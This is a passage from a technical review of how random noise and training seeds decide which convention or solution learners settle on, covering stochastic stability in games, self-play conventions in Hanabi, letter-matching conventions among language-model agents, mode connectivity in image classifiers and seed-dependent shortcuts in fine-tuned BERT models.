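Three papers changed this picture by assuming that players never stop making mistakes: Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). Foster and Young introduced the central definition, that a state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the system spends near it does not vanish as the noise goes to zero. Kandori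 and colleagues counted the mistakes needed to move a finite population from one convention to another. In Young's model, players respond to a random sample of recent play. He showed how to compare any number of conventions by adding up the mistakes along the paths between them that require the fewest.

Suppose each player picks the wrong action with probability ε, independently of the others. Leaving all-B takes 16 simultaneous mistakes, and leaving all-A takes 6. For small ε, these events have probabilities of order ε^16 and ε^6. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so the ratio of time spent at A to time spent at B is of order ε^16/ε^6 = ε^10. With a mistake rate of one in ten, this ratio is roughly one in ten billion. B is the stochastically stable convention, although everyone would earn more at A.

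The waiting times follow from the binomial distribution.

| Mistake rate ε | Mean rounds to leave all-A | Mean rounds to leave all-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 69 | 800 billion |
| 0.05 | 2,300 | 4 × 10^16 |
| 0.01 | 21 million | 5 × 10^27 |

The number of mistakes has the role that the height of the barrier has in Kramers' formula.

### Fading noise and persistent noise

In the urn, the effect of each draw shrinks as balls accumulate, and so does the total effect of all later draws, so chance in the early draws permanently affects the final share. In the game with mistakes, a wrong choice in round one million disturbs the population as much as one in the first round. The share of time the population spends in each state over the long run therefore does not depend on where it started.

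Reaching the stochastically stable convention can take a very long time. At a mistake rate of 1%, a population that starts at all-A will probably still be there after a million rounds, so its convention would appear to be fixed by its starting point. The theorem is correct, but stochastic stability would give the wrong forecast for that population over any shorter period.

The outcome also depends on how fast the noise fades. If the mistake rate in round t is t^(−1/6), which falls to 10% only after a million rounds, the chance of leaving all-A in round t is proportional to 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so the population is certain to leave all-A. The chance of leaving all-B is proportional to t^(−8/3). These chances have a finite sum, so the population leaves all-B only a finite number of times and eventually stays there for good, at the same convention that persistent noise selects.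 If the mistake rate falls as t^(−1/2) instead, both sums are finite, and the population can stay forever at whichever convention it reached by chance early on.

In learning algorithms, the noise often comes from small samples. Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, analysed two players who observe N of each other's moves before they adjust their strategies. The random spread in their strategies shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, much as a larger batch reduces SGD noise. Galla's examples are the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, so they show where the noise comes from but don't involve a choice between conventions.

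Whether learning has several stable outcomes can depend on the learner as well as the game. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, studied a general learning rule that includes both repeating rewarded actions and replying to an opponent's past play. In coordination games, learning has several stable end points, close to the conventions, when players respond strongly to payoffs. When players forget quickly and respond weakly, learning leads to a single random mixture of both actions.

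With many players, persistent noise may not erase the effects of history on any practical timescale. *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud, 2024) models agents who each choose between two options and whose rewards depend on everyone else's choices. Some pairs of agents gain by agreeing, and others lose. When these influences are mutual, the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents, and small changes in the starting state or the network of influences lead to different equilibria. Noise moves the population between equilibria, but the ones it visits become more stable the longer the system runs.

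### Waiting times, neighbours and the model of mistakes

Glenn Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) addressed the waiting-time problem by showing that the wait can be short, even in a large population, if people respond only to a few neighbours. When everyone responds to the whole population, the number of mistakes needed grows with the population. In the game above, increasing the number of players to 42 would raise the number of mistakes needed to leave all-A from 6 to 11. At a mistake rate of 1%, the mean wait would rise from 21 million rounds to about 3 trillion.

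If the 21 players are arranged in a ring, each responds only to their two neighbours. A player with one A-neighbour and one B-neighbour earns 2 on average from A and 3 from B, so chooses B. If two adjacent players choose B by mistake, each now has a B-neighbour and so stays with B. B then spreads by one place in each direction per round and covers the ring in ten rounds. At a mistake rate of 1%, two adjacent players make this mistake together about once in 500 rounds, and more often in a longer ring. A cannot spread in this way, because A is the better reply only for a player with two A-neighbours.

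Ellison's argument makes stochastic stability a credible forecast for some populations, but only if one convention has an advantage at the border between groups. If matching on A gave the same payoff as matching on B, a player on the border would be indifferent, and neither convention would spread.

In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996), James Bergin and Barton Lipman raised a different objection, that the selected outcome depends on how one models mistakes. In the example, suppose players at all-A experiment less because they are earning more, so that their mistake rate is ε³ while players at all-B still err at rate ε. The six mistakes needed to leave all-A now have a probability of order ε^18, compared with ε^16 for leaving all-B. A becomes the stochastically stable convention, even though the game and the basins are unchanged. They showed in general that a suitable choice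 of mistake rates can select any of the stable conventions. In the tilted double well, uneven noise similarly reversed which outcome was favored in the long run.

Some plausible models of mistakes preserve the original result. Under the logit rule, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its payoff, so mistakes that reduce the payoff more are rarer. If one player at a time revises their choice by this rule, the population still spends most of its time at B when the noise is weak. But the logit rule is an assumption about behaviour that is difficult to check in human populations. In artificial agents, the experimenter sets the exploration rate or the sampling temperature and can measure the mistakes directly.

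### Conventions that agents learn in self-play

In self-play, a program controls all the players in a game and improves their strategies together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a problem with this method using a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn 1 with the partner they trained with. But separate training runs need not settle on the same lever, so agents from two different runs usually fail when paired. Across 30 seeds, self-play agents did almost perfectly in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

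Hu and colleagues use the term "cross-play" for a test that pairs agents from separate runs. It can reveal differences in behaviour that ordinary scores do not show, because two runs may produce equally good but incompatible conventions.

The other-play method changes what the agents train for. The designer lists the game's symmetries, the ways to relabel it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. During training, each player sees the game under its own random relabelling. A player who pulls a lever worth 1 now matches its partner only one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11, while the 0.9 lever is unique and pays 0.9 every time. The agents therefore choose the 0.9 lever in every run, and chance no longer influences the outcome because this lever doesn't require an arbitrary choice.

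The larger test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited supply of hints about colour and number. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues started from an existing method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), and in some versions added an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable. For each version they trained 12 agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

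| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Chance is not the only possible cause of the fall from 23.97 to 2.52, because most of the pairings join agents with different network designs. Only 24 of the 132 ordered pairings join agents that differ only in seed. Hu and colleagues say that no SAD agent coordinated with any other, which includes those 24 pairings. However, an earlier published self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. Hu and colleagues picked that agent for its good cross-play score, so its 3-point loss is probably smaller than the typical loss. A new seed can thus lead to an incompatible convention,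 but how often it does so depends heavily on the training method. The experiment also did not separate the effect of starting weights from that of exploration.

The conventions were arbitrary. One agent hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play discourages codes tied to a single colour, but a code that gives every colour hint the same secret meaning still works however the colours are relabelled. The worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and other-play used all colour hints to mean "play your fifth card". In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents score 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 in cross-play. The paper's own method, which starts from agents that use no conventions, leaves a significantly smaller gap between the two scores.

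Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. Because the other-play agent was also trained with the auxiliary task, the trial does not isolate the effect of other-play.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) gives a cleaner case, in a tiny version of Hanabi where one player must signal which hand chance has dealt. It trained agents in 30 self-play runs of 10,000 iterations, each from a different random starting strategy. In each run the agents learned one of two opposite codes, and agents with different codes miscoordinated. All the runs used the same algorithm and game, so network design cannot explain the split.

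### Conventions among language-model agents

Language models can form conventions without any change to their weights, because the record of past play in the prompt affects the next choice. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each prompt included the agent's last five interactions but did not mention a wider population. The randomness in these runs came from the pairing of agents, the shuffled order of the list and the random sampling of the models' answers.

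With each of the four models tested, all from 2023 or 2024, the whole population settled on one convention. To see which convention won, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and ran each model 40 times. They also started populations with every agent agreeing on one letter, then added agents who always chose the other, to find how many it took to overturn the agreement.

| Model | Runs ending on M | Runs ending on Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
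|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 40 | 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 | 0 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama-2-70b | 36 | 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In two of the models, every run ended on M, so chance did not select the outcome. Testing single agents before they interacted would not have revealed this bias, because without any history none of the four models had a statistically significant preference between the letters. The bias appeared in how agents responded to earlier rounds. After two failed rounds in which a Llama-3.1 agent played M and then Q, it chose M next 85% of the time. After two failed rounds in which it played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated across a population, this asymmetry was enough to make M win every run.

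Claude's split of 26 to 14 is weaker evidence of a shared bias than the paper suggests, because 40 fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Claude's two conventions were also equally hard to overturn. How much of the outcome is due to chance can also depend on the names of the options, even for one model in one game. Llama-3 populations always chose X over Y, but chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs.

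The counts of committed agents resemble the counts of mistakes in the economists' models, except that a committed agent repeats its choice every round, while a mistake lasts only one round. Under Llama-3.1, agreement on Q collapsed without any committed agents.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that knowing the game does not tell an agent which letter to choose. When asked, the models also said they were playing a single opponent and advised repeating whatever had succeeded. If every agent rigidly followed this advice, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. The reply is convincing about which convention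 wins, but it is harder to rule out that training data taught the models a general habit of adapting to a partner.

Populations on a fixed network often remain divided. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks in which every agent had three neighbours, and ran 432 games with ten letters. After 1,600 pairwise interactions, many populations still used several letters, although neighbours usually agreed. More letters remained in use when networks had tight clusters and when agents had longer memories. With a memory of ten interactions, the clustered networks settled after about 190 interactions and the others after about 615, but the clustered networks remained more divided.

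Ellison found that local interaction speeds up agreement. The result differs here because all conventions in the letter game have the same payoff, so none has an advantage where two groups meet. The agents' choices fit the economists' assumptions fairly well. At every memory length, a model in which agents reply to their partners' recent moves predicted their choices better than one in which agents repeat their own rewarded moves.

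Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested groups of ten agents for 200 rounds. Without a record of past interactions, none of 45 runs ended in agreement. With a record, all five models tested reached full agreement at some point in every run, but not every model kept it. Qwen2.5-14B ended in agreement in only 6 of 18 runs, while the 7B and 32B versions did so in all 18. At the longest memory, an average of 70% of Qwen2.5-14B pairs matched in the final round. A single dissenter in a group of ten would leave 80% of pairs matching, so more than one agent had stopped agreeing.

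The researchers also mixed four models and let only agents with similar preferences meet. Of the 126 runs with memory, 21 ended in agreement. That number rose to 31 when the same agents took part in each round but met random partners, and to 78 when the program also chose the participants at random, with the number of meetings unchanged. Pairing similar agents kept rival conventions apart, but leaving some agents without partners for long periods did at least as much to keep the population divided.

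## Copies of one image classifier

The language-model agents in the letter game keep their weights fixed, and an observer can tell which convention they reach from their choices. Training an image classifier produces thousands or millions of weights, and the network's test score reveals little about which basin it is in. To find out when chance determines the outcome, researchers copy a network partway through training and finish training each copy separately.

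### The branching experiment

Frankle and colleagues begin with a network that has random weights and follow four steps:

1. Train the network for k steps.
2. Make two exact copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own SGD noise.
4. Average the two finished networks in 30 evenly spaced proportions and measure the error of each average.

If W₁ and W₂ are the finished weights and E(W) is the share of images that a network with weights W gets wrong, then

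barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − [E(W₁) + E(W₂)] / 2

where α runs from 0 to 1. If each copy gets 8% of the test images wrong and the worst average gets 40% wrong, the barrier is 32 percentage points. The team calls the network stable at step k if the barrier is below 2%. This margin allows for measurement noise, and it matches the small rises in error that earlier researchers had found along curved paths between networks. For each k, the team averages results over three starting points and three data orders. The copies share every weight at step k, so only the noise after that step can separate them.

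With k = 0, only LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, was stable. For all the others, the error midway between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, which is 90% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. They all became stable later. ImageNet, the data set in the last two rows, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Data | Weights | Stable from | Share of training | Test error then | Final test error |
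|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 266,000 | the start | 0% | – | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 14.7 million | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 274,000 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 27.1 million | pass 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 25.5 million | pass 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

When the networks become stable, they classify images much better than chance but still have much left to learn. The weights of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are still closer to their starting values than to their final ones. For the two ImageNet networks, the times in the table depend on measuring the barrier with test images. When the barrier was measured with training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the branching points the team tried.

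Copies that branch later also have fewer steps left to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern even if the network's state at step k made no difference. To check this, the team trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps after the branch and restarted the learning rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the shorter remaining time does not explain the result.

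In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found much the same timing. The barrier between copies of a ResNet-20 fell close to zero if they branched after two to five passes through the data. The 2,000 steps in the earlier experiment amount to about five passes. The pattern also held in runs of 200 passes at a constant learning rate, so a later cut in the rate does not cause the stability.

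Fort and colleagues also tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one image would change the network's output on another. The kernel changed rapidly while the barrier between copies was high, then slowed to a steady pace at about the time the barrier disappeared. Chance therefore selects the basin during the same few passes in which the kernel changes fastest, but the experiment does not show that one causes the other.

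### Weights and answers within one basin

Copies that branch after the network has become stable still end up far apart. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues found that the distance between the finished copies is more than half the distance a network travels during its whole training. Every average of the two copies still reaches full accuracy, so networks in the same basin can have very different weights.

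The evidence on behaviour is less consistent. Frankle and colleagues found that two copies classify roughly the same number of images differently whether they branched early or late, and that this number is unrelated to the barrier. Fort and colleagues found that copies in different basins disagree more often than copies in the same basin, and that disagreement keeps falling the later the copies branch. Their measure is the share of images on which two copies disagree, divided by the share expected if the copies made their mistakes independently. For two ten-class networks with 8.3% error each, the expected share is about 16%.

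Both groups studied ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the different scaling seems unlikely to explain the contradiction. Other experiments support a link between basins and mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' small digit network, copies that branched after the freezing time made much the same mistakes. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) also reports that networks from the same basin tend to share more mistakes than networks from different basins. A network's basin probably gives some information about its behaviour, but even copies in the same basin disagree on a noticeable number of images.

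Pruned networks that were unstable, meaning sensitive to noise, were also less accurate, which was not true of the full networks. Frankle and colleagues trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their values at an earlier step and trained it again. When they reset a heavily pruned ResNet-20 to its starting weights, it was unstable. Its copies had about 11% error and disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images, half the maximum possible at that error rate. When they reset it to a step at which it was stable, the error fell to 8.5% and the disagreement to about 350 images, or 21% of the maximum.

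The loss can stay flat along the line between two copies while its curvature changes. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the branching experiment and also measures the curvature along the line. Measured by the ratio of the highest value to the lowest, the loss varied more than the curvature for copies that branched early, and the curvature varied more for copies that branched later. SGD noise tends to push a network towards flatter regions, so higher curvature along the line could keep two copies apart even where the loss does not rise. The paper calls this an entropic barrier.

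Whether a barrier is measured in loss or error also matters. Hepburn and colleagues report loss barriers between 0.1 and 1 in cases where accuracy along the line dropped by up to 15%. They call these barriers small, but a rise close to 1 is substantial, because a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3.

### Changing a single weight

In the branching experiment, the copies receive different noise from step k to the end of training, so the result cannot show whether they need continuing noise to separate or whether one early difference is enough. Kwok and colleagues tested this by disturbing one copy once and then giving both the same random draws. They also made the hardware arithmetic deterministic and confirmed that two undisturbed copies finish identical.

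Their main experiments used a ResNet-20 with about a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. They disturbed the weights either along the gradient of one extra batch, which imitates an additional training step, or in a random direction. They measured each disturbance as a share of the overall size of the initial random weights. At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01% in either direction reliably produced a large barrier between the finished copies.

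They then applied disturbances of this strength to fewer and fewer weights. Changing just one weight was still enough to send two runs into different basins. That change was much smaller than the rounding differences that parallel hardware introduces, which suggests that hardware arithmetic alone can have the same effect on two runs with the same seeds.

The sensitivity fades quickly. The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when the team applied them about 125 steps (0.5%) into training, while the learning rate was still warming up to its full value. Halfway through training, only disturbances of 10% of the network's initial size produced any barrier.

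These results refine the timing from the branching experiment, which counts a network as stable once ordinary SGD noise can no longer move it to another basin. A larger push can still move it after that point, but the network continues to become more robust. The direction of the push matters little at the start of training, but later a push along a batch gradient separates the copies more than a random push of the same size.

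In a direct comparison of the two experiments, a single disturbance as large as the noise in one training step produced lower barriers than separate noise throughout the rest of training. The copies can therefore diverge without continuing noise, but it makes them diverge more.

### What makes training more or less sensitive

Kwok and colleagues changed one part of the training setup at a time. Extending warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made the network more stable. Using a wider, shallower network of similar size also improved stability and had the largest effect of any single change. Combining these two changes improved stability further but did not remove the barrier for disturbances at the start of training. Networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, were less stable than those trained with plain SGD.

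The paper's main text reports that quadrupling the batch size improves stability and that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, reduces it. An appendix reports the opposite for both. The large-batch networks trained for only 10,000 steps, so the runs differed in more than batch size.

A larger batch has a clearer effect when noise is present. Hepburn and colleagues studied a related case in which the noise comes from the data. They trained two copies from the same start on different halves of a data set, keeping the batch order and the random image changes the same. With batches of 32 images, barriers developed between the copies for every type of network except those with a single hidden layer. Larger batches and lower learning rates partly removed the effect. The experiments used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and satellite images, mostly with five starting points per setting.

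Networks that have already learned a related task are usually much more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on CIFAR-10. When they disturbed one copy by 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning, the copies finished 39.4 units apart with no measurable barrier between them. A disturbance a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart, again with no measurable barrier. Even the smaller disturbance led to very different weights, but the copies stayed in the same basin in both cases.

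More pre-training can make the barriers larger. The same team fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were largest for the most heavily trained checkpoint. OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, showed the same tendency when the team fine-tuned it on mathematics problems from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text).

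A vision transformer followed the same pattern. The version with additional training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the version without it. The team speculates that long pre-training makes a model brittle by fitting it too closely to its original data, but did not test this. Each fine-tuning result is also an average of only two runs.

### Does a barrier mean a different solution?

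Reordering a network's units doesn't change its function, but that alone can create a barrier. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first unit multiplies its input by 1 and the second by −1. Swapping the units makes the incoming weights −1 and 1. Halfway between the two versions, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every x.

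A third unit with an output weight of zero makes it possible to go around this barrier:

1. Set the spare unit's incoming weight to 1, which does not affect the output.
2. Gradually transfer the first unit's output weight to the spare unit, which now computes the same thing.
3. Change the first unit's incoming weight to −1 and transfer the second unit's output weight to it.
4. Change the second unit's incoming weight to 1 and transfer the spare unit's output weight to it.

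The first two units have now changed places, and the output was correct throughout. The path is made of straight segments joined at corners. Theorists have proved that in sufficiently large networks, which have many spare units, such paths connect all the reordered versions of a solution.

Curved paths also connect networks from separate training runs. According to *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), teams led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov were the first to construct them at scale. Straight paths are rarer, but *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that they commonly appear when the networks share an early part of their training or when a researcher has matched up their units.

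Matching the units is difficult because a layer of 64 units has about 10^89 possible orders. In 2022 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks trained from different starts would have no barrier between them if their units were reordered correctly. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues then developed practical matching methods, and *BUMP* (2026) credits them with demonstrating pairs of networks that had no barrier once their units were matched.

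If the conjecture holds, many apparently different basins are copies of one solution with its units in a different order. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) found partial support in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*. They trained two VGG-16 networks from different starts, and reordering the units of one reduced the error barrier from about 70% to between 3% and 8%. The same reordering worked at earlier stages of training, and for copies branched from the two networks after about the first five passes.

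But aligning networks in pairs does not show that every run finds the same solution, because that would require one fixed order for each network that removes the barriers to all the others at once. Sharma and colleagues tested this by aligning two networks to a third and then measuring the barrier between the first two. That barrier fell as the networks became wider but remained much higher than when they aligned the two directly to each other.

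### Testing whether copies are reorderings of each other

Kwok and colleagues applied Ainsworth's method, which searches for the reordering that brings two lists of weights as close together as possible, to their disturbed copies. The reordering did not lower the barriers at all. Since the method usually lowers barriers at least somewhat for networks from different starts, the team argues that the disturbance changed what the network learned and did not just rearrange its units.

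But the search may have missed a better reordering, because finding the best one is computationally intractable in general and the method only approximates it. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, matching by weights failed during the first 80 or so passes through the data, although the reordering found at the end of training worked at nearly every stage. For the transformer models that Kwok and colleagues studied, matching by weights always left the units in their original order.

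The shared start could also bias the search. If each unit keeps a trace of its initial weights, the original order may be the closest match in weights even when another order would give a lower barrier. The method still returned some swaps in the ResNet copies, and more when the barrier was higher, so this bias can't have prevented every swap.

Averaging can also reduce the variance of the signal, even when units are well matched. If two units' outputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has three quarters of that variance. Over many layers the signal can fade, which raises the averaged network's error. Correcting for this loss sometimes removes a barrier that remains after alignment. The loss should matter less in the ResNet test, where the networks rescale the signal within each layer.

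Kwok and colleagues fed the same 1,000 images to both copies and compared the internal representations output by their last block of layers. The measure, angular CKA, compares how each network arranges the images relative to one another, so it does not depend on finding the right order for the units. It is zero for identical arrangements and increases as they diverge. Earlier and larger disturbances led to greater differences, and copies with higher barriers between them also had representations that differed more.

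Copies with different representations could still give the same answers, so the team combined the outputs of each pair into a single prediction to check whether they did. For the ResNets, the combined prediction was more accurate when the copies' representations were less alike. Combining two networks that gave the same answers would not improve accuracy, so at least some of the differences in representation affected which images the copies got wrong. Vision transformers did not show this trend.

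Together, these tests make it likely that early disturbances lead the ResNets to somewhat different functions. The copies still perform similarly overall, with average test accuracies between 88% and 90% across the training recipes.

### Separation without new noise

The disturbed copies separate by a different process from the noise-driven escape that Kramers' formula describes. In the double well, when two copies are on the same side and receive the same pushes, the gap between them shrinks roughly as e^(−2t), so they almost always cross together or not at all. The gap grows only near the boundary, where the loss curves downwards.

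When two copies start at 0.1 and 0.1001 and receive identical noise at T = 0.01, they end at different minima in about 1 of every 4,000 pairs, compared with 27% of pairs given separate noise. The ResNet copies, however, diverged reliably after a disturbance of 0.01%. A single smooth boundary could explain this only if every start happened to lie extremely close to it. More plausibly, the boundary is heavily folded or small differences grow early on.

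The curvature of the loss determines whether a gap grows. In a direction with curvature h, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a small gap between two copies by 1 − ηh. The gap shrinks if h is between 0 and 2/η. It grows if h is negative, as on a ridge, or if h exceeds 2/η, because each step then overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands farther from it than it started.

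Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove that overshooting can make the outcome unpredictable without any noise. They study a network with two weights, u and v, whose loss is (uv − 1)²/2. If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and each update is the same as a noise-free step in the double well:

w_new = w − η(w³ − w)

At a step size of η = 0.01, runs that start at 2.00 and 1.99 both end at +1. At η = 0.66, the first run goes through −1.96, 1.72 and −0.49 and ends at −1, while the second goes through −1.90, 1.36 and 0.60 and ends at +1. A run that starts at 2 can converge only if the step size is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3, it jumps between 2 and −2 forever.

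When u and v can differ, the loss has infinitely many minima. Liang and Montúfar show that near the critical step size, an arbitrarily small region of starting points contains some that lead to minima with very large weights and others that lead to a saddle. At smaller step sizes, nearby starts lead to nearby outcomes. The proofs cover simple models that multiply weights together, but they also observed sensitivity to the starting point in deeper networks trained on real data.

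It is less clear whether ordinary training is chaotic in this sense. In a standard chaotic system, small gaps grow exponentially, so a disturbance ten times smaller takes a fixed number of extra steps to reach the same gap. Kwok and colleagues tracked the barrier and the distance between copies throughout training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves for disturbances of different sizes were almost indistinguishable.

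Tiny causes still have large effects, but the usual mathematics of chaos does not predict how the copies separate. The differences between copies may grow exponentially in the first few steps, then level off too soon for measurements over the whole run to show it. The experiment does not establish this, and the team leaves the mechanism open. When Fort and colleagues describe early training as chaotic, they mean that the final basin is sensitive to SGD noise, which does not require exponential growth.

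The ResNets were most sensitive at the very beginning of warm-up, when the learning rate was lowest, so large steps are not an obvious explanation either. But a longer warm-up made them more stable, which suggests that the size of the early steps has some influence on whether the copies separate.

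## Language models that learn one of two rules

Copies of an image classifier can disagree about individual pictures, but it is hard to say what rule each copy follows. This is easier with language models, because researchers can write sentences on which two known rules give opposite answers. They have run such tests on a pre-trained model fine-tuned 100 separate times and on small models trained from scratch.

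### When two rules fit the same data

In the bracket task, both rules gave the same answer to every input from the training source, so an ordinary test could not show which one a model had learned. A larger test or more training data from the same source would not help.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They show that these models can behave very differently from one another when deployed, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and other fields.

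Underspecified training data allow runs with different random seeds to learn different rules, but do not guarantee that they will. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) defines a learner's inductive bias as its preference among the rules that fit its training data. A network's design and training method may make this bias so strong that every run learns the same rule, and chance affects which rule is learned only when the bias leaves more than one possible.

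### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of one pre-trained BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from many kinds of English text. For each pair, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

Every copy began with the same pre-trained weights, about 110 million, and added a small new classifier with about 2,300 more. The copies differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each copy's seed set both, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

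The copies were nearly interchangeable on ordinary MNLI examples. Their scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 examples, compared with about 72% if their mistakes had been independent. The small spread in scores may be mostly due to chance in which test examples were chosen. If the disagreements were independent across examples, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.19 percentage points, and 100 such scores would typically span about one point.

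Ordinary tests sometimes reveal real differences between seeds. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, which he estimates would fall to 0.21 on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. The larger model's standard deviation would fall only from 2.24 to 2.08, so most of its spread came from real differences between runs.

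McCoy and colleagues then tested their copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the other's words. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the results for pairs where the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow from the first. Random guessing would score 50%.

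| Type of pair | Example | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
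| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A score near zero means the copy almost always gave the answer the shortcut predicts. On overlapping pairs where the second sentence does follow, every copy scored at least 93%. The copies therefore differed in how often they departed from the shortcut, but none had fully learned the grammar, since even the best scored well below 100% and all of them failed on passives. Across all five types combined, scores ranged from 5% to 55%.

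The shortcut fits MNLI slightly less well than the other rule, because MNLI's ordinary examples include some overlapping pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. McCoy and colleagues give one such pair that all 100 copies got wrong. These pairs are evidently too rare to keep every run from learning the shortcut.

### Clusters of BERT models

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss surface has many equally attractive minima, so the seed determines which one a model reaches. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on the same 100 models. The researchers averaged the weights of pairs of models, shifting the balance from one model to the other in steps of one tenth, and measured the loss of each average on 512 ordinary MNLI examples. The loss rose little between any two of the five models that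 did best on the overlapping HANS sentence pairs, or between any two of the five worst. It tended to rise much more between one of the best and one of the worst.

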